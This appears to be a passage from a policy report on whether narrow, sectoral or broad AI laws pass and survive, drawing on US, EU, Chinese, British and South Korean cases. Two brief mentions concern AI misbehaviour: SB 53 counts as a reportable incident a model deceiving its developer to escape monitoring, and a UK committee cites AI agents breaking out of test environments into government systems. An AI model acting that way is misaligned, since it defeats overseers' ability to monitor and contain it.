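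In Brazil, by contrast, the copyright rules may be helping to keep the bill moving. Advisers to President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva see payment for protected works as the bill's main advance, according to Grupo de Diarios América. The government has made the bill a priority partly for that reason. If the Chamber removed the payment rules, it might please the technology industry but lose the government's help in getting the bill onto the agenda.

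The Chamber also can't remove the copyright rules on its own. Because the bill started in the Senate, any changes the Chamber makes go back there, and the Senate can reject them and restore its own version. This makes an agreement between Ribeiro and Gomes useful to both houses. It also weakens any threat by deputies to delete the copyright rules, since they can be sure of stopping those rules only by holding up the whole bill, including the duties on high-risk AI.

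A less drastic option would be for the Chamber to keep the duty to publish summaries and the right to forbid training, and leave payment to a separate law. That would come close to the EU approach that the industry groups say they could accept, and Brazil could begin enforcing the safety provisions while Congress argued about payment. But copyright holders would have to trust Congress to return to the issue, and they have little reason to, because the copyright bill has been pending since 2019.

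## Whether narrower bills pass more often

Supporters of splitting a broad AI law usually assume that the parts will pass more easily than the whole. That assumption needs checking, because Brazil's copyright bill has been pending on its own since 2019. Evidence comes from political scientists' research on how large and small bills fare in the US Congress, and from several US states that had tried more than one kind of AI bill by 2026, sometimes with the same sponsor.

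### What a fair comparison needs

The simplest method is to count how many broad and narrow bills become law, but this can give the wrong answer. Suppose a broad AI bill has ten provisions and a 40% chance of passing. Its sponsors could instead introduce each provision as a separate bill. The seven easy ones would each have a 50% chance of passing, and the other three, including a duty to hire outside auditors, would each have a 5% chance.

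| | One broad bill | Ten narrow bills |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of new laws | 0.4 | 3.65 |
| Expected number of provisions enacted | 4 | 3.65 |
| Chance that the audit duty passes | 40% | 5% |

Splitting appears to work about nine times better when measured by the number of laws, but the broad bill is slightly ahead on the number of provisions. Someone who cares mainly about audits would want to keep them in the broad bill.

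Sponsors also choose which parts to separate. If they moved only the seven easy provisions into narrow bills, the broad bill's chance of passing might fall to 10%. Narrow bills would then seem five times as likely to pass, but only because the sponsors had left the hard provisions in the broad one. A fair test must compare bills with similar contents.

People tend to use "narrowing" both for removing whole subjects from a bill, which is splitting, and for keeping the subjects but weakening the duties. If a bill passes because its duties are weaker, that is little evidence about whether splitting helps.

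### Bills that pass inside other bills

Congress enacted about 828 bills per two-year term in the 1950s but only 339 per term in the decade before 2022, according to Roll Call (2022). The number of pages of law has not shown the same decline, because legislators now put much more into each bill.

*Hitching a Ride* (Krutz, 2001) studied the largest of these packages, known as omnibus bills. Krutz started with 1,180 major bills from 1949 to 1994 and counted a bill as omnibus if it was unusually long and covered either at least three major policy areas or at least ten smaller ones. Congress enacted more than 98% of the 242 bills that qualified.

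Krutz then examined 3,190 bills that Congress seriously considered between 1979 and 1994. Leaders attached 511 of them, or 16%, to an omnibus bill. About 98% of those became law, compared with 28% of the rest. That means roughly 40% of the successful bills in the sample passed as part of an omnibus bill.

In 1982, for example, Senate leaders attached an airport development programme to a popular tax bill. The programme's supporters had failed several times to bring it to a vote, partly because of disagreements about its direction and partly because nine committees had a say in it. The chair of the House aviation subcommittee later said that a separate bill would have attracted "contentious amendments".

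Krutz found that opposition in Congress raised a bill's chance of being attached by up to 30 percentage points, and opposition from the president raised it by up to 39. Bills whose subject was spread over many committees were also more likely to be attached. Prominent bills were much less likely to be, which Krutz explains by the risk that members and presidents would retaliate if leaders denied them a proper say on important matters.

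This finding suggests that a small, obscure AI provision is more likely to pass as an attachment to another bill than a well-known one. The failure of the moratorium on state AI laws is consistent with this, since it was among the most prominent AI proposals of 2025 when Republicans tried to attach it to must-pass bills.

Breadth alone doesn't give a comprehensive AI law a 98% chance of passing. Omnibus bills are built around a core with wide support, often a budget, and most broad AI bills have no such core. Party leaders also leave out provisions that might defeat the package. In addition, Krutz chose the major bills by how much coverage they had received in *Congressional Quarterly*, a publication that follows Congress, so the sample omits broad bills that nobody took up.

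Casas, Denny and Wilkerson later used software to find attached bills, which they call "hitchhikers" in *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020). The software compares the text of bills that seemed to fail with the text of laws from the same Congress. In a summary for LegBranch, *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, they report that about half of the bills that became law over two decades did so inside other bills. Counting these roughly doubles the number of members with at least one successful bill, and many of the additional members belong to the minority party.

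The 2010 health care law, often called Obamacare, is one example. It began as a seven-page bill about mortgage help for military personnel and grew to 900 pages. No Republican voted for the final law, but it included nursing home transparency rules from a Republican's bill.

The true share of hitchhikers may be higher still, because the researchers counted only complete bills from the same Congress, not single clauses copied from old bills. In *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes*, Volden, Wiseman and colleagues looked for bills substantially embedded in laws over 30 years. They found that more bills now become law inside other measures than on their own, though the pattern varies a lot between policy areas.

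A count of stand-alone laws would therefore miss about half of the narrow bills that succeed, because those bills pass as part of other legislation. The evidence from Congress supports drafting a provision so that it can be detached and then attaching it to another bill, which is different from asking legislators to vote on it separately.

### Rules that limit a bill to one subject

Most US states restrict what legislators can combine in a single bill. Gilbert (2006), in *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process*, counts 43 states with some form of single-subject rule, two of which apply it only to spending bills. Nebraska's constitution, for example, says that "No bill shall contain more than one subject". The Romans adopted a similar rule in 98 BC, banning laws made of unrelated provisions.

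The rules are meant to stop both logrolls and riders, but Gilbert argues that courts should stop only riders. A logroll leaves the majority that votes for it better off. With a rider, for example, a committee adds an unpopular clause to a bill that 80% of members want. Those members accept the clause because they can't remove it or don't have time to, and its sponsor gives them nothing in return.

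Gilbert proposes that judges ask whether a majority of legislators would support part of a bill if they voted on it separately and kept all their promises to each other. Part of a logroll would pass that vote, and a rider would fail. The US Congress has no single-subject rule, but the Senate in effect ran this test on the AI moratorium in July 2025, when only one senator voted to keep it in the budget bill.

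Comparing states that have single-subject rules with states that don't is a poor test of whether narrower bills pass more often, because "subject" has no agreed definition. One California judge observed that almost any two measures share a subject if one defines it abstractly enough. A drafter could plausibly call "artificial intelligence" a single subject and cover hiring, chatbots and frontier models in one bill.

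Minnesota has a single-subject rule and still passes enormous bills. MinnPost (2019) reported that state senator John Marty, a critic of the practice, found that the number of bills passed had fallen fourfold in four decades, with no drop in the amount of legislating. So states with a single-subject rule do not necessarily pass narrow bills.

Strict enforcement also causes problems. *What's Next for the Single Subject Rule?* (2011) describes a study of 765 votes by judges in single-subject cases about ballot initiatives, laws proposed directly to voters. In states with aggressive enforcement, a judge's party strongly predicted the vote. If judges treated ordinary laws the same way, a strict rule would in effect let them veto a bill after it had passed. The Illinois Supreme Court, for instance, struck down a broad crime law on single-subject grounds and dismissed a gunrunning charge that depended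 on it.

### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

California offers the closest comparison between two AI bills. State senator Scott Wiener sponsored both, and both dealt with catastrophic risks from frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 in September 2025. The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) with the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

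| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs, plus some modified versions | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for companies earning over $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Publish a plan, follow it and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a plan and follow it |
| Release | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Publish a report on the model, including a summary of risk assessments |
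| Shutdown | Be able to shut down the model promptly | No duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No duty, but the plan must cover the use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Cloud providers | Identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model | No duty |
| Oversight | A new Board of Frontier Models | No new board |
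| Protected whistleblowers | All employees, as well as contractors | Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents |
| Main fines | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for repeat violations | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 1047's fines would have applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For the cheapest model the bill covered, the maximum fine would have been about $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, it could have reached $300 million. A company that can spend $1 billion training a model could treat SB 53's $1 million fine as a minor expense.

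The change in what counts as an incident may matter as much as the longer deadline. Under SB 1047, a company would have had to report the theft of a model if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 requires a company to report unauthorised access only if the access has caused death or bodily injury. If thieves copied a dangerous model but had not yet used it, the company would not have to tell the state.

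SB 53 kept some important duties. A large developer breaks the law if it ignores its own safety plan or makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using its models internally. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Still, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* calls the law a "weaker sequel", and the missing duties justify that description.

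This pair of bills is weak evidence for splitting. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, described SB 1047 as the broader bill, but both have the same main subject. The rules for cloud providers are the only large part that could easily have been a separate bill. Wiener mostly removed or weakened duties on developers, so the comparison shows that lighter duties were easier to enact.

SB 1047 and SB 53 both passed the legislature. The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. The votes for SB 53 were 45 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate, according to Fisher Phillips. A study of votes in the legislature would therefore count both bills as successes, even though the governor vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. Overriding the veto would have required two-thirds of each chamber, which in the Assembly meant 54 votes, six more than SB 1047 had received.

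According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill judged models by their size and cost instead of the risk of using them, and so left out small models used in dangerous settings. He later signed SB 53, which has the same weakness because it also relies on a threshold of 10^26 operations. Since he signed it with that issue unresolved, size was probably not his decisive objection to SB 1047. The burden of the bill's duties is a more likely one, although he may also have changed his position on thresholds.

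Newsom could also defend signing a bill more easily the second time. After the veto, a group of experts he had convened recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and SB 53 largely followed that advice. The compromise gave California an enforceable law in January 2026, a year later than SB 1047 would have taken effect. It is impossible to know whether Newsom would have accepted audits as well. Illinois has since enacted an audit requirement, even though California dropped the idea.

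### New York, Texas, Virginia and Connecticut

By CCIA's count, about 12% of 2025 state AI bills became law. On its own, that figure can't show whether narrow bills did better, because it combines bills that make a small change to a criminal law with bills that try to regulate every important use of AI. The histories of individual bills are more informative.

New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, is about frontier models. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. They kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which is stricter than California's, and created an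 office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

The two states reached similar results in different ways. New York governors often negotiate amendments after a bill has passed and sign it on the understanding that legislators will adopt them. Hochul could therefore weaken the RAISE Act without vetoing it, whereas California's governor vetoed the first bill and legislators had to pass a new one. How easily a legislature can revise a rejected bill may matter as much as how broad the bill is.

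In Texas, Representative Giovanni Capriglione proposed a wide-ranging bill, HB 1709, in December 2024. It would have required companies that build or use high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies using such AI would also have had to assess its impact. After industry criticism, Capriglione introduced a replacement, HB 149, in March 2025, and Governor Greg Abbott signed it that June.

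The new Texas law still covers AI in many fields, but it lost its main safety provisions and requires much less of private companies. It bans them from developing AI intended, for example, to encourage self-harm or unlawfully discriminate against people. A company whose hiring software discriminates by accident would not break the ban, whereas under HB 1709 it might have had to look for the problem in advance. Most of the law's other duties fall on government agencies.

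Virginia's HB 2094 was a more modest version of Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI. It would have applied only where a system's output was the main basis for an important decision, such as one about a job or a loan. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025, arguing that its burdens would drive away jobs and investment and that existing laws already protected consumers. The narrower definition did not help because Youngkin opposed the kind of duty the bill imposed, regardless of how few systems it covered.

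Connecticut is the most awkward case for anyone who believes that narrow bills do better. In both 2024 and 2025, the Senate passed a broad AI bill sponsored by James Maroney, and the House dropped it after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto. Smaller measures did pass in 2025, including a ban on deepfake revenge porn and money for AI education. Most of them became law inside the state budget, according to Hartford Business Journal's *What are the new AI laws in Connecticut?*

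Maroney tried again in 2026 with SB 5, which has 39 sections. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*, it regulates companion chatbots, hiring software, social media and the labelling of AI-generated content, and protects whistleblowers at frontier developers. Ropes & Gray (2026) call it one of the most comprehensive state AI laws so far. The bill passed the House 131 to 17 and the Senate 32 to 4 (Broadband Breakfast, *Connecticut Passes Bipartisan AI Regulation Bill*, 2026), and Lamont signed it.

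Connecticut could combine so many subjects partly because it is one of the seven states without a single-subject rule. But it had no such rule in 2024 or 2025 either, so something else must have changed. One difference is that Lamont helped write the new bill with Maroney and the attorney general, according to the Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026). As that title suggests, the bill also let him take credit for rules on children's social media use.

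The bill also left out the most disputed duties. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) note that employers who use AI to make decisions about workers must disclose it but need not assess its risks, and that the term "algorithmic discrimination" does not appear in the law. So Connecticut weakened its rules for hiring software and combined them with other subjects, some of them popular, which is nearly the opposite of splitting the law.

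Sorting the bills by breadth and by the weight of their duties on companies gives a rough picture.

| | Heavier duties | Lighter duties |
|---|---|---|
| Many uses of AI | Virginia HB 2094: vetoed; Texas HB 1709: replaced; Connecticut's 2024 bill: dropped after a veto threat | Texas HB 149: enacted; Connecticut SB 5: enacted |
| Frontier models only | California SB 1047: vetoed; New York's RAISE Act as first passed: signed only after a deal to weaken it | California SB 53: enacted; RAISE Act as amended: enacted |

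In these cases, bills with lighter duties passed more often, while breadth did not predict the result. Nine versions of bills from five states are too few to prove a rule, and Colorado's law is an exception because it imposed heavy duties and still passed. Connecticut's 2025 bill also fits poorly because it failed, although the *Hartford Business Journal* describes it mainly as a requirement for companies to disclose their use of AI, a fairly light duty.

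If governors object to duties such as audits and release bans, putting those duties in a separate bill doesn't remove the reason for a veto. A broad bill lets legislators offer something in exchange for those duties, as may have happened in Connecticut.

### A narrow federal law and a large defense bill

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, is the strongest example of a narrow AI bill that passed by itself. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Online platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty. The Senate passed the bill without a recorded vote, and the House passed it by 409 to 2.

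The bill imposes substantial duties, so it shows that Congress will sometimes regulate AI strictly when the harm is obvious and easy to describe. Some civil liberties groups warned that platforms would delete lawful material to be safe, but few legislators wanted to vote against a bill that protected teenagers from fake nude pictures. The same political pressure that makes some killer amendments hard to resist also helped this bill pass.

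Even so, the bill needed two attempts. The Senate had passed an earlier version in December 2024, too late for the House to hold a separate vote, so party leaders added it to a large spending package that seemed certain to pass. Trump and Elon Musk attacked the package for reasons unrelated to the deepfake rules. The leaders replaced it with a much shorter bill that left those rules out, and the sponsors had to start again in January.

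The passage of the TAKE IT DOWN Act is weak evidence of how bills on testing or audits would fare. The Act addresses a harm that people already recognise, and few companies wanted to defend the practice it bans. Sponsors separated it from the wider AI debate because they expected it to pass. Comparing its success with the failure of broad AI bills would repeat the mistake in the example of the seven easy provisions.

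Several other AI measures became law in the annual defense bill of December 2025. The bill directed the Defense Department to set security requirements for the AI it buys and to establish a committee on the future of advanced AI, including systems that might match or exceed human abilities. It also restricted the department's use of AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Most of these provisions bind the government and its suppliers, so they faced little opposition from the rest of the industry.

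One part of the bill went further, letting the Treasury restrict American investment in Chinese companies working on advanced technologies, including AI. Supporters had pursued such rules for years, and an earlier version was in the same spending package that collapsed in 2024. Some in the financial industry objected to the rules, and several committees had a claim to the subject. Krutz found that attaching a measure to a larger bill helps most in this situation.

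But lawmakers can't get every proposal passed by adding it to a must-pass bill. The Senate's version of the defense bill would also have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia, the leading maker of those chips, opposed the rule, and negotiators left it out of the final text. They also left out the proposal to preempt state AI laws. Because negotiators could drop either proposal without endangering the rest of the bill, the bill's popularity did little to protect either one.

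### Two liability laws with different fates

The EU's AI liability directive, which the Commission withdrew in 2025, is the clearest example of the risk of relying on separate bills. Its failure is easier to interpret when compared with the new product liability directive. The Commission proposed both on the same day in September 2022, and Parliament and the Council adopted the product liability directive in October 2024.

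The two bills shared some of their most important tools. Both would let courts order companies to disclose evidence, and both would make it easier for victims to prove their case when the technology was too complicated to examine. So opposition to these tools in general can't explain why only one bill passed.

The product liability directive replaced a 1985 law that every member state already applied but that had an obvious gap, since it did not clearly cover software. The new directive dealt with all kinds of products, so governments and companies that cared little about AI still had reasons to want a settled text. The AI bill dealt with claims based on someone's fault, which national law mostly governs, so governments would have had to change their own rules for the sake of one technology.

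The AI bill would also have added less once the product directive had passed, because people injured by a defective AI product could already rely on the new rules. The directive still left a gap, but it was harder to campaign on. For example, someone whom a hiring system unfairly rejects has usually suffered no injury or property damage, so they can't claim under product liability law.

The bill's supporters included Axel Voss, the German member who led Parliament's work on it. He wanted to continue and called the withdrawal a strategic mistake. But he had little to trade, because the AI Act was already law and Parliament could no longer offer concessions on it in return for liability rules. Research on EU lawmaking suggests that trades across separate laws are hard to arrange in any case. The liability rules that passed were attached to a law that governments already wanted to update.

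## Laws written sector by sector

Sectoral AI rules can often build on existing law, as the EU's product liability directive does. Cars and medical devices already have safety laws and regulators, so legislators mainly have to decide what difference AI makes.

### How sectoral drafting changes the bargaining

A sectoral bill needs the same formal approvals as a broad one. In the EU, Parliament and the Council would both have to pass a law on AI in hiring, just as they passed the AI Act. But fewer of the people involved would have a reason to block it. Neither interior ministers who want facial recognition for the police nor music publishers care much about hiring software.

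When a sector already has a regulator, lawmakers also avoid much of the argument about who enforces the law, which was one of the open questions in the AI Act talks in November 2023. A financial regulator, for example, already has inspectors, legal powers and years of records on what goes wrong in banks.

In some sectors, companies themselves want a law because existing rules keep their product off the market. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* calls autonomous driving the clearest example, since older traffic laws did not anticipate cars without drivers. Going without a new law hurts the industry, so it will accept safety duties in return for permission to operate. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is roughly such a trade. Companies got a legal route to market for self-driving cars, and in return they take responsibility for how the cars drive and must cooperate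 with safety investigations. A chatbot's maker has no such reason to accept new duties, because it can already sell its product.

The main drawback of sectoral laws is that the regulated industry has more influence over them. Banks are one lobby among dozens on a broad AI bill, but they may be the only people who follow every clause of a bill about AI in banking. The regulator also has to keep working with them afterwards. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to obtain the regulation that suits them. So a sectoral bill may pass easily because the industry has already weakened it.

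Sectoral laws also leave gaps. A companion chatbot that teenagers ask for advice about depression may be neither a medical device nor a toy. Even where the sectors are clear, legislators may not pass a law for each one. Suppose they could cover the eight sensitive areas in Annex III of the AI Act with one bill that has a 50% chance of passing, or with eight bills that each have a 70% chance. The single bill would cover four areas on average and the separate bills 5.6. But if the eight results are independent, there is about a 94% chance that at least one area will have no rules. That may be acceptable if the risks in each area are separate, but it is worse if one faulty model can cause harm in all eight.

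### China's separate measures

China has regulated AI mostly through narrow rules, divided by type of service rather than by industry. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, leads the work and issues the rules jointly with other agencies.

| Subject | In force since | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Register influential algorithms, let users switch off personalised recommendations, avoid unfair price differences |
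| Synthetic media | January 2023 | Label material that could mislead people, check users' identities, get consent before editing someone's face or voice |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | Use lawful training data, and pass a security assessment if a public service could influence opinion |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | September 2025 | Add visible labels and hidden ones in the file's data |

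Later rules could build on earlier ones. The 2022 rules required companies to register their algorithms, and the rules on synthetic media and generative AI extended that registration system. Labelling began as a general duty for synthetic media, and the 2025 rules then detailed how to apply the labels. Regulators could learn from one duty before extending it, without settling every question about AI at the start.

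China's regulators still had to compromise on their generative AI rules. The April 2023 draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate, with fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). Under the final version, which seven agencies issued in July, companies only have to take effective steps to improve accuracy. The agencies also removed the specific fines and exempted AI that companies develop or use without offering it to the public.

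A single AI law has made much less progress. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft in its 2023 legislative plan. Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) found that the law had not moved up the list of priorities two years later. In March 2026, the head of the national legislature's standing committee promised more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026). In its plan that May, the State Council went further and promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation", according to a translation published by the National Law Review.

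Meanwhile, the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article, in force since January 2026, supports research and calls for stronger ethical standards and risk monitoring, according to China Services Info's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law highlighting safe AI development*. Adding it was evidently easier than agreeing on a new law.

The slow progress of China's broad law may have been deliberate, though it looks like the deadlocks in Brussels and Washington. DigiChina describes a habit in China of delaying sweeping laws until problems become highly visible. Disagreements between Chinese ministries mostly stay private, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a law is blocked or the leadership just doesn't want it yet.

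Legislators elsewhere can learn only so much from China's speed. Its agencies issued all four sets of rules without a vote in the legislature, and no opposition party or second chamber could delay them. Some of the rules also serve political control, such as the requirement that generative AI services uphold "core socialist values". But other countries could copy the way China extended one registration system from rule to rule. A parliament would first have to pass a law giving a regulator the power to do this, and opponents could try to block it.

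### Britain's regulators and the missing AI bill

Britain has relied on existing regulators by choice. In a March 2023 white paper, the Conservative government asked them to apply five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, in their own fields. It did not propose a new AI law.

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised a narrow AI bill that would "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*. Only a few companies would have faced duties, and the government had a large majority in the House of Commons, but it did not introduce the bill. In June 2025, the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it for at least a year to prepare a broader one that would also cover copyright. Adding that disputed issue was therefore part of the reason for the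 delay.

The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's plans for new laws, did not mention an AI bill either. DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) explains that the government chose to put AI rules into sector-specific reforms instead. The Police Reform Bill, for example, would create a legal framework for facial recognition.

Two parliamentary committees have since called for new AI legislation. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described the existing law as "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some of the harms from AI, but none coordinates the others. Developers can also pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to find or prevent a fault. The committee wants a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator.

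In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's safety rules. For example, the government can't demand access to a model before its release, and developers have no general duty to report serious incidents. The committee doubts that any single approach is enough and proposes combining five, including targeted changes to the law, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention. So even supporters of legislation differ on how much to put into one law.

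Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said in the autumn that there was no point in doing "a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier model in Britain. A lawyer Breese quotes called this an overstatement, because copyright holders can sue developers but the law doesn't forbid training as such. The minister's argument also doesn't cover models trained abroad, which British people use every day.

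The government has turned to a bill on another subject, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which toughens security rules for services such as health, energy and water. On 19 October, the government proposed an amendment on AI-related cyber incidents and left the details to secondary legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Ministers write secondary legislation under powers an act gives them, and Parliament examines it less closely than a bill.

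In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) objects that the clause came so late that Parliament would have little chance to examine it. The criticism is fair, since the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. Ministers might prefer a late amendment because they can add it to a bill that is close to passing and postpone the arguments about what the tests should involve.

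On 30 November, Andy Burnham, the prime minister, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety among the G20 countries. He indicated that common international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government hopes for an agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027 and has set no date for a bill. A British majority could pass the law alone, but this approach ties it to talks in which other governments can delay an agreement. Burnham conceded that some safeguards might have to come before the summit.

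### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea chose a single AI law over modular drafting. Legislators had first proposed an AI framework law in July 2020, and the National Assembly elected in 2024 merged 19 bills into one by agreement between the parties, according to the OECD (2026). A committee approved the merged bill unanimously on 26 November 2024, according to the law firm Yulchon.

A week later, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and the Assembly impeached him for it. The Assembly still passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December, with 260 of 264 votes, according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The crisis can't have caused the parties' agreement, because they had reached it before Yoon's declaration.

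The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI and to manage risks in "high-impact" uses such as health care, hiring and loans. Several kinds of compromise helped it pass or eased its introduction.

| Disputed provision | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain kinds of AI | Dropped |
| A principle in an earlier bill that companies could release AI first and face regulation later | Dropped |
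| Assessments of how high-impact AI affects people's basic rights | Softened to a duty to make an effort |
| Fines | Capped at 30 million won, about $20,000, with none for at least the first year |
| The exact limits of the safety duties | Left to a government decree |

Legislators left out the bans because industry was concerned about excessive regulation, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill*. Civil society groups had opposed the "release first" principle. So each side lost the provision its opponents disliked most. The two sides may have traded one provision for the other, or the parties may have removed whatever threatened a quick agreement.

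The bans could be separated from the rest of the Act because the duties on high-impact AI work without them. The Act also gives the industry benefits in return for its duties, including support for research, data infrastructure and start-ups. This exchange, like the earlier example of mandatory testing in return for research money, would have been harder to arrange across 19 separate bills.

South Korea passed a broad AI law, which is evidence that such laws are not too complicated to pass. But its legislators had an easier task than those in Brussels or Washington, because the National Assembly has only one chamber and the duties in the bill were lighter. The maximum fine, unlike the EU's, would hardly matter to a large developer. As in the US states, how heavy the duties were seems to have mattered more than how many subjects the bill covered.

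### Models that belong to no sector

Companies can use the same general-purpose model in every sector, and some failures happen before anyone uses a model in any sector. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points to recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems. A health or transport regulator has no obvious responsibility for a developer's internal tests.

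The problem also arises after release, in incident reporting. Suppose a fault in one model leads to a wrong dose in a hospital, an unfair loan refusal at a bank and a wrong exam mark at a school. Three regulators may each record a minor error. The developer is best placed to see the pattern, but sectoral laws may require reports only from the hospital, bank and school.

Testing has a similar problem. Suppose a thorough test of a model costs 10, and each of six regulators would gain 3 from the results. Together they would gain 18, but none would pay for the test alone. They could split the cost, at less than 2 each, although each might hope the others would pay. They would also need legal access to the model.

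Britain's AI Security Institute partly solves this problem by testing models for the whole government. But it is not a regulator and depends on developers' cooperation. The committee warns that this arrangement does not guarantee access to new models before release, or action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

A sectoral scheme can also reach developers through their customers. Smith explains that if an energy company uses a model, the British cyber bill could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier. This might cover most leading developers, since they sell to so many organisations. But the duties would arise from a customer's use of a model, so they poorly suit dangers that appear while the developer is still training or testing it.

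Supporters of sectoral laws can reply that developing frontier models is a sector of its own. Many countries regulate electricity companies separately from the hospitals and factories that use the power, and legislators could do the same for AI developers. California's SB 53 takes this approach. South Korea's broad law similarly includes separate safety duties for systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

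The reply is convincing as far as drafting goes. A frontier-model law can cover testing and incident reporting together, under one regulator that supervises only a few companies. It doesn't have to settle how the police use facial recognition or which safety law applies to toys.

The bargaining may still be harder than in an older sector. Legislators have long accident records for cars, but they have to judge many of the gravest risks from frontier models before any disaster has happened. The developers also know far more about their models than most regulators do. Unlike the makers of driverless cars, they don't need a new law to sell their products. In 2024 Britain promised a narrow law on frontier models, but it has not reached Parliament.

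Smaller countries have another difficulty, because most leading developers are in the United States or China. A company could respond to a smaller country's strict testing duties by releasing its models there late or not at all. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The risk is real, but the EU's figure is only four percentage points higher than Britain's, even though only the EU has a comprehensive AI law.

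A frontier-model law would also need to be linked to the sectoral laws. A hospital choosing a diagnostic tool, for example, would need the developer's test results, and sector regulators would have to report faults to the frontier regulator. Otherwise, the errors in the hospital, bank and school would remain in three separate files.

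## Whether safety provisions survive after enactment

A narrow law may pass sooner than a broad one, but lawmakers can still weaken its safety provisions after it passes. In May 2024 Colorado enacted the first US state law with broad duties for high-risk AI. Two years later, before the state had enforced any of those duties, the legislature replaced the law with a lighter one from the same sponsor.

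### Six ways to lose a provision

Legislators can repeal a provision, amend it to require less, or postpone it. Each of these normally takes a new bill, so the veto players who made the law hard to pass also make it hard to undo. A regulator can also leave a provision unenforced, a higher level of government can preempt it, and a court can block it or strike it down, all without the legislature's consent.

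| Route | Who can use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | The legislature | Colorado's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination |
| Amendment | The legislature | The EU's narrower definition of "safety component" |
| Postponement | The legislature | The EU's high-risk duties |
| Non-enforcement | A regulator or attorney general | Colorado's 2024 law in the summer of 2026 |
| Preemption | A higher level of government | Proposed in the FRONTIER Act, but not enacted |
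| Court challenge | A court, once someone sues | A federal order against Colorado's 2024 law |

Non-enforcement is easy to miss because the text of the law stays the same. It can also result from a small budget. Colorado's 2026 law covers automated decisions about jobs, loans, housing and more. Its duties begin halfway through the first budget year, for which legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the law. They assumed the department would need the equivalent of 0.4 extra full-time employees, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

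### Research on how long laws last

The compromises that help a bill pass may also lead Congress to amend it sooner. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied which significant US laws later Congresses amended, and found that laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than laws written by strong, unified ones. They later found that Congress amended laws sooner if they had passed under divided government, when no party controls both Congress and the presidency. According to Zilis, divided government and disagreement between the two chambers also made courts more likely to interpret a law.

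By this reasoning, a federal AI law that needed votes from both parties to pass the Senate would start at a disadvantage. But an amendment can strengthen a law as well as weaken it, so a law that Congress amends early hasn't necessarily failed.

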